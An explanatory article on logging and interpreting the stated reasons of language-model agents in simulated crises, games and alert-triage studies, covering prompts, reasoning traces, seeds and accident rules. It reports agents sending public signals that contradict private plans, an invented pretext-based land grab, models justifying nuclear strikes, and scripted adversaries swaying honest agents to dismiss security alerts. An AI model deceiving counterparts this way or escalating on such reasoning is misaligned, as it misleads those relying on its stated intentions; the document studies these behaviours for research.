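# Recording and reading the stated reasons of language-model agents in multi-agent simulations

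## Simulations with language-model agents, and the kinds of reasons they give

A language model is a program that continues text by predicting, piece by piece, which words are likely to come next. In the 2020s, researchers began placing these models in simulated games, diplomatic crises and small societies, with each model playing one participant, such as a head of state or a card player. A model in this role is called an *agent*. Ordinary software, called the *simulation engine*, tracks the state of the simulated world, sends each agent its instructions (the *prompt*), applies the agents' decisions and writes a log. Political scientists use these simulations to study how crises escalate, game theorists to study cooperation, and AI safety researchers to study how models behave when they have rivals and something to win.

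In many simulations, the agents also give reasons for their moves in plain language each turn. Any text that gives such reasons is a *rationale*. Rationales accumulate quickly. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) collected almost 32,000 of them from seven tournaments of a simple two-player game.

### How a simulation runs

Suppose two invented states, Varn and Osk, face each other across a river, and a language model governs each. A *turn* is one round in which each agent must act. At the start of turn 6, the engine stores where the troops are, who holds each valley, and what both sides did on turns 1 to 5.

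The engine first has to put those facts into words, since the model works from text and can't consult a map. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that does this for the board game Diplomacy, in which seven European powers negotiate, ally and betray one another. For every army and fleet, the software lists the adjacent territories, the nearest enemy units and the shortest path to each. A finished prompt also contains the agent's role, the rules, the available actions, some history and the required answer format. The wording can strongly affect what the agent does. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote their instructions to favour attack, the share of orders telling a unit to stand still fell from 58.9% to 24.1% for Mistral-Small, a small model.

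The prompt is usually also the agent's whole memory. The model retains nothing between turns, so if the engine leaves a broken promise from turn 2 out of the prompt for turn 6, the agent has no record of it on that turn.

Next the agent replies, typically with a rationale and an action in a fixed format that software can split apart. The engine checks the action before applying it, so the *chosen action* (what the agent selected) can differ from the *executed action* (what the engine applied). In the Diplomacy software, an agent that doesn't answer within 30 seconds, or answers with an invalid order, gets another try before the engine makes the unit hold its position. The engine rejected between 6% and 14% of orders, depending on the model. After applying the actions, the engine updates the state, adds the turn to the history and writes the prompts for turn 7.

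A *run* is one playthrough of a scenario, from the first turn to the last, and a single run is only anecdotal evidence. Runs of the same scenario can differ because the engine draws random numbers, for instance to decide whether an accident happens, and the model picks each next word at random from the likely ones. A *seed* is the number that fixes the engine's draws, so that researchers can repeat them exactly or vary them on purpose. It doesn't ordinarily fix the model's word choices, which is one reason researchers play the same scenario many times. Duffy and colleagues, who found that results varied widely from game to game, ran 20 games in which the model under test always played France and the same small model played the other six powers. They also developed a method of saving a game at a critical moment and replaying only that phase, 30 to 120 times, which uses about an eightieth of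 the text that full games would.

### Why researchers want reasons as well as moves

On turn 6, Varn sends two brigades to the river. The move alone has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have mistaken Osk's military exercises for the start of an attack, which we can call fear without claiming that a model feels any. It may have misread the prompt and thought the river was 100 kilometres inside its own territory. Or it may intend to seize the bridge while promising peace.

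The stories matter because they lead to different predictions. If the agent acted on a perceived threat, a reassuring message from Osk might bring the brigades home. If it misread the map, a clearer prompt would bring them home. If it wants the bridge, reassurance from Osk would encourage it to take the bridge. A researcher who wants to predict or repair the agent needs to know which story is true, and can't tell from the move alone.

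Older simulations seldom raised this problem because researchers wrote the agents' rules by hand. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that included both language models and ten classic hand-written strategies. In each round, two players each cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation earns them 3 points each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. The best known of the hand-written strategies, Tit for Tat, cooperates on its first move and then copies its opponent's last move, so anyone who sees it defect knows why. A language model has no such readable rule, so Payne and Alloui-Cros instructed it to give its reasoning before every move, followed by a single letter, C or D.

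One published rationale shows why it helps to record both an agent's moves and its stated reasons. Google's Gemini defected on the fourth move of a match and cited the opponent's record (two defections, one cooperation), the 25% chance that the match would end after any given round, and the likelihood that the opponent would defect again. The opponent was Generous Tit for Tat, a strategy that opens with cooperation and defects only in reply to a defection. Its two defections must therefore have been replies to two by Gemini, which the rationale leaves out. A reader with only the rationale would mistake Gemini's defection for a prudent answer to a hostile player. The moves would be enough to work out who defected first, but not to learn that Gemini's text treated the opponent as the unfriendly party.

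### The kinds of rationale, and who reads them

"The model's reasoning" can refer to several different kinds of text. They differ in when the model writes them and in who reads them, inside or outside the simulation, and both differences affect what a researcher can do with them.

A *prompted rationale* is one that the prompt instructs the agent to write, usually before it acts. A language model produces text from left to right, and earlier text can affect what comes next, so reasons written before an action can influence it. Agents are usually told that nobody will read their rationales. In an early crisis simulation, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the prompt describes the text as private thoughts for the agent's own planning that "won't be shared with anyone," although the researchers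 read all of it. A prompted rationale can show which considerations the model had already written down when it produced the action, including the threats it named, the options it compared and any facts it got wrong.

When the prompt asks for reasons after the action, those reasons can't influence the action, and the model writes something that fits what it has already done. The reader is whoever asked, normally the researcher. The text is decent evidence of how the model justifies an action, and so of what it treats as an acceptable reason. It is weaker evidence of how the action came about, unless the model reasoned about the action elsewhere before taking it. The text may still have later effects if the engine copies it into the next prompt.

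Many current systems use reasoning models, which generate working before their answer whether or not anyone has asked for reasons. This working is called the *reasoning trace*. It serves as scratch paper, and no other agent in the simulation reads it. It can be the most informative of these texts for a researcher because it can include options the model considered and dropped, calculations, and remarks about the prompt, though developers do not always release it in full. The trace also complicates the distinction between reasons given before an action and reasons given after it. If a model settles on a move in its trace and then writes the "reasons before acting" that the prompt demands, the log shows those reasons before the action even though the model wrote them after deciding.

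Unlike private text, a public message is a move in the game, because other agents read it and may change course in response. A message counts as public if at least one other agent can see it, so a confidential note from one government to another qualifies. On its own, a message shows what the sender wants others to believe, which may differ from what the sender writes privately. Its value comes from comparing it with the private text, so designers keep the two channels separate. Duffy and colleagues give each Diplomacy agent a private strategic diary, which is included in its later prompts, while its negotiation messages go to the other players. An agent that promises support in a message while planning an invasion in its diary provides about the clearest evidence of deceit that these experiments produce.

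Finally, a researcher can interview the agent after the run, asking why it acted as it did on turn 6, and is then the reader of its answer. Because the model retains nothing by itself, the interviewer has to supply the log or continue the same conversation. The interview can show how the model interprets the record of its own conduct, and it can suggest hypotheses for the next experiment. Hindsight weakens the answer as testimony about the original decision, because the material it draws on includes everything that happened after turn 6.

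### One move, five texts

In the example of the two brigades, suppose that territory decides the game on turn 10, and that Osk holds exercises on turn 5 and shells the bridge on turn 8. Varn's agent might plausibly write the following five texts, in this order.

| Text | What Varn's agent writes (invented) | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | "Exercises could be cover for an attack, probably aren't. Protest on turn 4 did nothing. Territory counts at turn 10; the bridge decides the valley. Their exercises give me a pretext. Go now." | Nobody in the simulation |
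| Rationale before the action | "Osk's exercises may hide an attack. Two brigades at the river would make a crossing costly." | Nominally the agent itself |
| Public message | "Our brigades are on routine rotation and will leave in two days." | Osk |
| Rationale after the action | "A firm but limited step was the best way to preserve the peace." | The researcher |
| Interview after the run | "Osk was about to attack, as the shelling of the bridge proved. I acted in defence." | The interviewer |

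A researcher with only the rationale given before the action would attribute this move to fear of attack. If the trace is also available, the move looks like a land grab and the rationale looks like a pretext for it.

The message is false on either reading, since no other text mentions a rotation. Together, the message and the private rationale show that the agent misled Osk, but not what it wanted. The rationale given after the action names peace as a value, which is compatible with either a defensive deployment or a conquest. The interview answer relies on the shelling of turn 8, which nobody could have known about on turn 6, so it can't be a reason the agent had at the time.

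I wrote the trace in this example to be the frank one. A real trace is also text that a model generated, so it isn't necessarily more truthful than the other texts. Whether any of them describes what produced the decision is a separate question.

### An early design: eight nations and 250 words

The crisis simulation by Rivera and colleagues is an early example of the full loop with off-the-shelf language models. Eight agents each govern a nation that is named after a colour and loosely based on a real country. The same model plays all eight agents in a run, and the researchers compared five models across runs, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A run lasts 14 simulated days. Each day, every agent can send any number of messages and take up to three of 27 actions, which range from trade talks through cyberattacks to a full nuclear attack. The prompt includes a warning that the agents' actions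 will have real-world consequences, and it contains no mention that the world is simulated.

Each reply gives the agent's reasoning in under 250 words, followed by the list of actions. Rivera and colleagues put the reasoning first because they wanted the actions to build on more strategic thinking and wanted text to analyse. Their paper cautiously refers to the agents' "apparent reasoning". The team's brief for policymakers, Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), omits "apparent" and says that the agents describe their reasoning before they choose.

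In the engine, each action changes quantities such as military capacity by fixed amounts, and a separate language model, always GPT-3.5, writes a short account of the day's consequences for the next day's prompts. In one example from the paper, Orange holds military exercises near Purple's border on day 1. On day 2 Purple builds up its forces, opens peace negotiations with Orange and sends high-level visits to Green and Pink. (These four actions exceed the limit, which the researchers didn't strictly enforce.) The engine raises Purple's military capacity from 6 to 7, and on day 3 every agent reads about it. The instructions to GPT-3.5 encourage it to be creative and to present its predictions as things that happened. An agent's reasons on day 3 may therefore rest on events that GPT-3.5 made up, and a reader has to check them against the prompt the agent saw before calling them mistaken.

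Rivera and colleagues ran each combination of five models and three opening scenarios ten times, for a total of 150 runs and, if every agent answered every day, 16,800 rationales. They analysed examples of these. GPT-3.5, playing Red, justified a full nuclear attack on Purple by the need to neutralise Purple's new nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, justified another nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." The study's escalation scale gives both attacks 60 points, so only the rationales distinguish the argument for pre-emption from the almost casual reason. These examples don't show how often either kind of reason occurred, and Rivera and colleagues left a quantitative analysis of the reasoning to future work.

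### Payne's nuclear-crisis tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, studied the same subject in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), with fewer agents and far more text per decision. He wanted to learn why the models acted as well as what they did, as he explains in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a short account for general readers. In each game, two players drawn from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

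The games draw on seven scenarios, such as a test of alliance loyalty or a race for minerals. Nine games have no deadline and can last up to 40 turns, while twelve have deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. On every turn, each agent picks one of 30 steps on an escalation ladder that runs from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The agents see descriptions of the steps but not the engine's numbers for them, which range from −95 to 1000. Both sides move at once, so each has to guess the other's move.

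A turn has three phases. The agent first assesses the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own abilities (*reflection*). It then predicts the opponent's next move and gives a level of confidence (*forecast*). Finally, it produces a public signal of what it intends and a private choice of what it will do, which may differ (*decision*). It also gives a private rationale for the choice and a "consistency statement", in which it has to reconcile its action with its forecast.

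The reflection and the forecast are rationales before the action in the strict sense, because the model writes them before it produces a move and the engine passes each one word for word to the next phase. The private rationale is harder to classify. Payne lists it after the action choice among the outputs of the decision phase, so if the models answered in that order, it is a justification of a move they had already written. Payne also describes the agents' assessments of their rivals as unprompted, but the reflection phase explicitly requires each agent to judge how well its opponent predicts its moves and reads its credibility. What the agents wrote on those topics may still be informative, but they addressed them because the prompt required it.

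According to King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, this structure makes the models' decision-making processes visible, but strictly it shows only the large amount of text the models wrote.

Separating the signal from the action is the most useful part of the design, because it lets a researcher compare declared intention with conduct on every turn. But Payne describes the signal's timing differently in two appendices. In one, the signal is communication within the turn, which the opponent must decide whether to trust. In the other, neither side sees the other's signal until the following turn. If the second description is right, a false signal can't mislead the opponent about the move it accompanies, because the opponent learns of both together. It can only shape a reputation that is useful later, so "deception" in this tournament would work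 over several turns rather than within one.

The engine also adds accidents. Once an agent chooses a step at the nuclear end of the ladder, the engine has a 5 to 15% chance of raising the action by one to three steps, and only the affected side learns that this was unintended. One such case shows why chosen and executed actions need separate names. On turn 19 of a game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 signalled an expanded nuclear campaign (725 on the hidden scale) and chose exactly that, with a rationale about strikes "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule raised the action to strategic nuclear war (1000). The signal and rationale match the action GPT-5.2 chose, but compared with the executed action, the signal looks like a lie and the rationale looks grotesque. Payne's main text explains the accident, but several of his footnotes still describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen strategic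 nuclear war. Models reached that step three times, twice by accident and once because Gemini chose it.

The rationales might help explain, for example, why GPT-5.2 played differently under a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one, as it escalated much further when time was short. The record of moves establishes this change, but Payne's explanation for it relies heavily on what the model wrote. He argues that training had given the model a preference for restraint which a deadline could override, and he grants that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

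The tournament ran to 329 turns and produced about 780,000 words of reasoning by the paper's count (Payne's account for general readers gives 760,000). Two agents acted on every turn, so each wrote nearly 1,200 words per turn on average, several times the limit that Rivera and colleagues set. Payne spread his 21 games over different scenarios, whereas Rivera and colleagues repeated each condition ten times. He regards 21 games as enough to identify major patterns but too few for statistical confidence in every finding. The volume of text doesn't make up for the small number of games, because all the words within one game belong to the same unfolding story.

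## What the engine records beside each rationale

A researcher can use a rationale as evidence only if they can match it with the prompt the agent read and the action the engine then applied. The engine can preserve these links by writing a record each time an agent acts. It has to do this during the run because the model may not produce the same text again, and the researcher may later need details that seemed unimportant at the time.

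### One record, field by field

Suppose Varn's agent, on turn 6, omits the line naming its action. The engine prompts it again and gets a valid reply, and then an accident rule moves the brigades farther than the agent ordered. A good record of that turn might look like this:

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Run and seed | Run 14, seed 4417 |
| Turn and agent | 6, Varn |
| Model version and settings | examplemodel-2026-03-11, temperature 0.7 |
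| Full prompt | All 1,900 words as sent |
| Raw output, first attempt | "Osk's exercises may hide an attack. I will reinforce the river." |
| Parse result, first attempt | Failed: no action line |
| Raw output, second attempt | "REASON: Osk's exercises may hide an attack. ACTION: two brigades to the river." |
| Parsed rationale | "Osk's exercises may hide an attack." |
| Origin of the rationale | Model's own text, before the action, second attempt |
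| Reasoning trace | Provider's summary only |
| Chosen action | Two brigades to the river |
| Executed action | Two brigades across the river |
| Cause of the difference | Accident rule |
| Entered memory | Varn's prompts from turn 7; never Osk's |

The engine should record the model version as the exact name it sent to the provider. Payne lists these names for the nuclear tournament. Of the three, only claude-sonnet-4-20250514 includes a date, which ties it to a single release. A provider can change the model behind an undated name such as gpt-5.2 or gemini-3-flash-preview. The engine should also record settings such as *temperature*, which controls how readily the model picks a less likely word.

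Researchers sometimes save the prompt as a template, with gaps for each turn's details. This saves space but leaves out details that a reader often needs. In Payne's games, each prompt has a panel with the opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns. A second panel keeps major betrayals for longer, and their prominence fades by about 15% a turn. If an agent justifies an attack on turn 12 by citing a betrayal on turn 3, a reader needs to see the second panel as it stood on turn 12 to tell whether the agent drew on it or made the betrayal up.

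The raw output belongs in the log beside the parsed rationale because parsers make mistakes, and a researcher who has the original can parse it again. Failed attempts to parse a reply belong there too, because the engine still has to do something when parsing fails, and what it does can look like the agent's decision. In the Diplomacy software of Duffy and colleagues, the unit stays where it is, which a reader could mistake for caution. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), a study of agents that sort security alerts, the software picks one of the two possible actions at random and flags the failure, which keeps the random choice from being recorded as the agent's judgement.

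The item in the last row of the table affects how much independent evidence a log contains. If the engine copies Varn's rationale into Varn's later prompts, Varn may cite Osk's exercises again on turns 7, 8 and 9 partly because it keeps rereading its own sentence. The four mentions of the exercises would then amount to fewer than four separate assessments.

### What existing recorders keep

Software engineers have begun to compare such records systematically, mainly for agents that write code, do research or work in offices. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and sets out ten criteria for logging methods, grouped under where, what and how to log.

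*Where* has three levels, and a simulation needs all of them: the whole run, the single call to a model or tool, and the message between agents. For instance, an engine that writes one entry per turn will lose Varn's failed first attempt, because the failure occurs within a single call.

*What* covers the state of the agents, the inputs and results of each operation, quantities such as time and cost, reasoning, and permissions. In a game, the permissions are the legal moves. Payne reports that no agent chose any of the eight conciliatory steps on the escalation ladder, from a symbolic concession to surrender. This is evidence about the agents only if those steps were legal moves when they chose.

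*How* distinguishes recorders built into the agent software from recorders that intercept traffic at its edges. In a simulation, a recorder between the engine and the model's provider captures every prompt and reply exactly as sent, but misses any accident the engine applies afterwards. A recorder inside the engine can capture both the messages and the accidents, if its designer made it save them.

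The ten criteria don't cover everything in Varn's record. Any plan or rationale that an agent exposes satisfies the criterion for reasoning, whether the model wrote it before or after the action and whether or not the prompt asked for it. No criterion mentions a seed, and none requires separate entries for the chosen and the executed action, although "inputs and results" comes close. A recorder could therefore meet all ten criteria and still not let a reader tell what an agent had decided. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that a detailed log may not provide enough evidence.

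Mesa-LLM, a toolkit for building simulations with language-model agents, has a general-purpose recorder. The documentation page *Recording Module* lists five kinds of agent event: observation, plan, action, message and state change. *Source code for mesa_llm.recording.simulation_recorder* shows that each event has seven fields: an identifier, a timestamp, the simulation step, the agent, the event type, the content and further metadata. The rationale would normally be in the "plan" event, which the documentation describes as "reasoning output and decision-making processes". Because the recorder stores text, this event can safely be taken as a record of the agent's reasoning output, but not of its decision-making processes.

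The recorder has no dedicated field for the seed, the language model's version, the full prompt, a failed parse or the executed action. The "model_class" entry it saves names the simulation's program, not the language model, because "model" means the simulation in this toolkit. No field links an action to the plan that preceded it, so a reader has to match them by agent, step and order, and has to guess if the agent planned twice in one step.

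By default, the recorder also marks a simulation "interrupted" if it stops before its maximum number of steps, which could mislead anyone who filters runs by status. Most of Payne's games ended in a knockout before the limit, so this rule would give a decisive victory the same label as a crash. Researchers can repair all of these gaps, because the content and metadata fields accept anything and the recorder allows custom events, but they have to know about them in advance.

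Payne's recorder, built for one game, is much richer. It saves 90 fields per turn for the two players together, including 32 for the reflection phase and 16 for the action. The table below compares the two with the records of Magistrali and Shani, as far as each publication describes them.

| | Mesa-LLM | Payne | Magistrali and Shani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | No dedicated field | Not listed | Results reported by seed |
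| Language-model version | No dedicated field | Named once for the tournament | Named once for the study |
| Prompt | The agent's observation | Opponent history shown to each player | Published template; logs allow the agent's memory to be rebuilt |
| Rationale | "Plan" event | Separate texts for reflection, forecast, signal and action | One sentence, with its origin |
| Action | One "action" event | The choice, with accidents filed under game state | Estimated probability and the action drawn |
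| Failed parse | No dedicated field | Not listed | Flagged |

### Turn 19 of the Regime Survival game

Payne's records preserved the difference between chosen and executed actions, but parts of the paper omit it. In *Regime Survival*, a game GPT-5.2 played against Gemini, each side has 20 turns and is told that defeat means the destruction of its government. On turn 17, GPT-5.2 signalled nuclear posturing (175 on the hidden scale) and carried it out. On turn 18, it signalled a nuclear threat (350) but launched only a conventional offensive (80). On turn 19, as described earlier, it signalled and chose 725, and an accident raised the action to strategic nuclear war (1000).

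The main text prints the last of these turns as "Signal 725, Action 1000" and then explains the accident. A footnote to the same passage reports that GPT-5.2 chose strategic nuclear war while describing it as "controlled" and "limited". Two more footnotes about the game also give 1000 as the choice, while another two correctly give 725. The same error occurs in a second game, where GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950), an accident raised it to 1000, and a footnote reports 1000 as the choice.

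Payne counts an action as matching its signal if the two are within 50 points. On turn 19, the chosen action matches the signal exactly, but the executed action is 275 points away from it and would count as deception. The rationale discusses military targets, while the ladder defines the executed action, 1000, as an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. A log with only the executed action would therefore make the model seem to contradict its stated reasons, when a random number had caused the mismatch.

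Gemini's forecast has a similar problem. It predicted an all-out conventional effort (100), which is 625 points below the action GPT-5.2 chose and 900 below the one executed. The 625-point error shows that Gemini badly misjudged its opponent, but understanding GPT-5.2 better would not have helped it predict the other 275 points.

Accidents were too frequent to dismiss as a curiosity. They occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games and about 7% of the actions. Payne's count of the thresholds each model crossed evidently uses executed actions, because it has GPT-5.2 reaching strategic nuclear war in 14% of its games and Gemini in 7%. If chosen actions are counted instead, GPT-5.2's figure falls to zero, below Gemini's. Payne says so plainly in the main text, but a reader who sees only the table will wrongly conclude that GPT-5.2 was the most extreme model.

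Payne doesn't specify which action the honesty figures use. If they also use the executed action, accidents could account for much of the apparent deceit. The paper's percentages and the approximate number of turns each model played imply that the three models together exceeded their signals by 50 points or more about 105 times. As many as 46 of those could be accidents. The true number is probably lower, since an accident can also happen to an agent that had already exceeded its signal or had chosen to do less than it announced.

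The same doubt applies to the paper's claim that Claude kept its word at low levels of escalation and exceeded its signals at high ones. Claude's actions went beyond its signals in 3% of cases below 200 points, 70% between 200 and 500, and 60% above that. Accidents happen only on the nuclear steps, from 125 upwards, and always raise the action, so they would help produce this pattern, but they can't explain all of it. In one game Claude signalled 175, acted at 850 and wrote that it was escalating far above what it expected from its opponent, so by its own account the jump was deliberate. Recalculating the figures from chosen actions, which the logs should allow Payne to do, would show how much of the pattern remains.

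Two details of the engine's rules further complicate the record. First, the chance of an accident is 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether the assessed risk of miscalculation is low, medium or high. That assessment appears to come from the agent's own forecast. If so, an agent that writes "high" instead of "low" triples its own chance of an accident, and a passage that looks like commentary affects the game. Second, in Payne's description of a turn, the engine calculates territory before the accident. Read literally, this means that the engine used 725 to determine territory on turn 19 while the opponent saw 1000, so a complete log would have to include which number each part of the engine used.

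Like a reader with an incomplete log, the agents read accidents as intentional. Their panel of past moves listed the opponent's action under "Chose" even after an accident. After one such accident, Gemini took Claude's record of going further than it had signalled as proof that Claude would break international norms to avoid looking weak. Payne criticises the models for attributing to character what was due to circumstance, but does the same with GPT-5.2 in several of the paper's footnotes.

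### Reasons for an action the model didn't pick

In Payne's game, the accident comes after the model has made its choice, whereas Magistrali and Shani's software made the choice itself. Their results show why a log should record where each rationale came from.

The researchers ran twelve agents on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. Each agent could escalate a security alert for human review or dismiss it as harmless. In every round, the software drew twelve pairs of agents, and the members of a pair chose without seeing each other's choice. Under the rules in the prompt, a match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced between one and six of the agents with scripted adversaries that always dismissed the alert, and watched whether the remaining agents followed.

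The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether they could predict behaviour under attack from the calm rounds. They used only those rounds to estimate how likely an agent was to dismiss the alert after seeing zero to five recent dismissals. They then calculated where the honest agents would settle once adversaries supplied some of those dismissals. For two, four and five adversaries, the forecasts missed the measured average by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A flat guess of 0.65 would also have fallen within the 0.05 margin that the researchers set in advance, though with larger errors. When the researchers removed or replaced the adversaries, the average moved back towards its earlier level.

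To make such forecasts, they needed a probability for every decision and not only the decision itself. Just before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to each candidate. At the point where the agent was about to name its action, the software read off the probabilities of the two labels, scaled them so that they added up to 1, adjusted them for temperature, and drew the action with its own random numbers. If *p* is the scaled probability of dismissal and *T* the temperature, the odds that the software used were

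(*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/*T*).

With *p* = 0.40 and *T* = 0.7, for example, the probability of dismissal is about 0.36. The model still wrote its own reply, an answer followed by one short sentence of explanation. At *p* = 0.40, it would typically answer "escalate" and give a reason for escalating. In about 36 of every 100 such cases, the software would dismiss the alert, but the model's explanation would be a reason to keep it open.

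The software discarded these contradictory sentences. In runs where agents could read each other's reasons, it then told the model which action had come up and asked for a new explanation, but didn't always get one. Magistrali and Shani report the results for 144,356 decisions by honest agents.

| | Agents see each other's reasons | Reasons hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 92,874 | 51,482 |
| Action contradicted the original reason | 27.2% | 3.3% |
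| Reason regenerated | 11.0% | 0% |
| Reason left empty | 16.2% | 3.3% |

A regenerated reason is a justification written after the fact. The model argued for one action, a random draw selected the other, and the model then wrote a reason for the selected action. That reason can't accurately explain why the action was chosen unless it mentions the draw, which the model couldn't see. Regenerated reasons would still pass a check for agreement between reasons and actions, but this agreement is not evidence that the reasons led to the actions, because the model wrote each reason to fit an action already selected.

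The 73% of reasons that remained unchanged should also be read with some caution. The prompt asked for the answer before the reason, so each reason explains an answer the model had already written, and the draw then happened to land on the same side.

The difference between 27.2% and 3.3% is hard to interpret, and the paper doesn't explain it. Contradictions should be common wherever the probabilities are close to one half. In the main scenario with hidden reasons, the average probability of dismissal ranged from about 0.53 to 0.69, which should have produced a contradiction rate well above 3.3%. The software may have treated text differently when no agent would read it. Magistrali and Shani present the rates as consequences of their instrument, and they are not evidence that privacy makes a model more consistent.

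The origin of the text matters because the reasons went into other agents' memories. A sentence that one agent wrote to justify a random draw became evidence about the alert for its partner. This affects how to interpret the study's test of whether shared reasons protect a population. With three adversaries who argued their case, the average probability of dismissal rose by 0.211 when honest agents' reasons were hidden and fell by 0.021 when they were visible. The difference was in the same direction in all eight pairs of runs. Most of this apparent protection comes from the populations' different starting points, because visible reasons had already raised the average before the attack, to 0.429 compared with 0.255 when reasons were hidden. During the attack, the averages were 0.408 with visible reasons and 0.467 with hidden ones.

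A stricter experiment used a similar alert and six adversaries. The researchers compared genuine reasons with hidden ones and with random words of the same length, and the software replaced every contradictory reason so that none was missing. Genuine reasons made the agents respond less to the attack but dismiss more alerts when there was no attack. In 60-round attacks, populations that read genuine reasons also reached the danger line (at least three quarters of the honest agents dismissing for three rounds in a row) an average of 39 rounds sooner than those that read random words. The size of that difference is uncertain because there were only six pairs of runs, but the experiment does not support the idea that shared reasons are a simple defence.

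### Traces that stay with the provider

A researcher can log only what the provider sends back, and for reasoning traces this is often less than the model wrote. In 2025, OpenAI withheld the full traces of its reasoning models. It returned the answer and a count of the hidden tokens, with a summary of the trace on request. Google returned summaries for Gemini. Anthropic returned the full trace for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but a summary for the Claude 4 models, so a provider's policy can change from one release to the next. DeepSeek returned the full trace of its R1 model. Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can save everything it generates.

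A summary may keep the main argument of a trace but omit an option that the model considered for two sentences and rejected. It also changes the wording, so a count of how often a model mentions fear or revenge would partly measure the habits of whatever wrote the summary. If a log files full traces, summaries and blanks under one heading, readers may mistake differences in company policies on releasing traces for differences between models.

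None of the six categories of saved data is a reasoning trace, so Payne's 780,000-word corpus consists of text that the prompts requested, which limits what it can show. Payne argues that a model can't look ahead to its decision while it writes the reflection, because the reflection comes first. That is true of the visible text, but if the model had already chosen its move in a hidden trace, the log wouldn't show it.

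### Why a seed doesn't bring the text back

The engine has to store all this because rerunning a simulation with the same seed may not reproduce the original run. Magistrali and Shani found that this can happen even on their own machines. In most of their experiments, one stream of random numbers determined who met whom, where the adversaries went and which actions came up. Several agents' requests ran at once, and the simulation used the next number in the stream for each reply as it arrived. Say the next two numbers are 0.31 and 0.78, and two agents each have a 50% chance of dismissing the alert. The first reply to arrive gets 0.31 and becomes a dismissal, while the second gets 0.78 and becomes an escalation. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which agent dismisses the alert, and that change affects every later encounter.

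The remedy is to separate the random draws. For their stricter experiment, Magistrali and Shani fixed the schedule of encounters in advance, used separate random numbers for the text and the actions, and processed requests one at a time. This works when the model's output is repeatable. In one of their set-ups, the same prompt to the same server produced the same text and the same probabilities.

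A hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, offers no such assurance. Some providers accept a seed for the choice of words, but the seed controls only the random draw, not the probabilities. To save time, the provider's machines process many customers' requests together, and the grouping varies with traffic. The grouping can change the order in which numbers are added, and because computers round the results of arithmetic, a different order can change the last digits. This usually has no effect, but when two candidate words are almost equally likely, it can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the rationale may then differ too. The provider may also change its software, or the model behind an undated name, between runs.

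If the log has every raw reply and every random draw, the engine can replay the run without calling the model, and a researcher can check each rationale against the state that produced its prompt. This works only until the researcher changes something that an agent would have read. If the researcher cancels the accident on turn 6, for example, Osk no longer sees foreign brigades on its side of the river. From turn 7 onwards, the saved replies answer prompts that no agent would have received, so the model has to write new replies.

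## How asking for reasons changes what agents do and say

Even a complete log covers only what an agent wrote and did under the prompt it received. The same agent might have moved differently without a request for reasons in the prompt. The wording of the request can also supply the content of the reasons. If the prompt for Varn's agent includes the question "Do you trust Osk?" every turn, Varn's rationales will contain many remarks about trust, and counting them will mostly measure the effect of the prompt.

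### Cooperation with and without reasoning

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested directly whether writing reasons changes an action. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that doesn't write a reasoning trace, play a single round of a public goods game. Each of four players starts with 100 points and either contributes all of them or keeps them. The game doubles the contributions and splits them evenly, so a contribution of 100 gives every player 50, including the contributor. If everyone contributes, everyone ends with 200. But whatever the others do, a player ends up with 50 points fewer by contributing than by keeping the points.

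When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write a list of reasoning steps first, cooperation fell steeply as the number of steps rose to five or six, and was 33% with 15 steps. In one five-step trial, the model clarified its objective, worked out and compared the consequences of each option, and finished with a step about uncertainty and ensuring self-interest. The game's instructions don't mention self-interest.

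Both conditions used the same model, so differences in training can't explain the drop. The reasoning condition also required a structured answer format, which is a minor confound. In a further test, Li and Shirado showed GPT-4o its first answer with the instruction "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again," and cooperation fell by 57.7%. This test has a larger confound, because the instruction suggests that the first answer needs work and directs the model to the payoffs, which favour keeping the points. A condition that only repeated the question would have shown how much of the change came from reflection.

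They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies. The table gives the number of cooperative choices in 100 trials.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

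Only the Claude row compares one model with reasoning off and on, and its cooperation barely changed. Reasoning had a larger effect in a game about sharing 100 points with a partner, where Claude's average gift fell from 41 to 32. The other rows compare separately released models, which may differ in many ways besides reasoning. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that, with the same prisoner's dilemma and the same prompt, cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5% across 25 models, and from 8% to 57% among Google's models alone.

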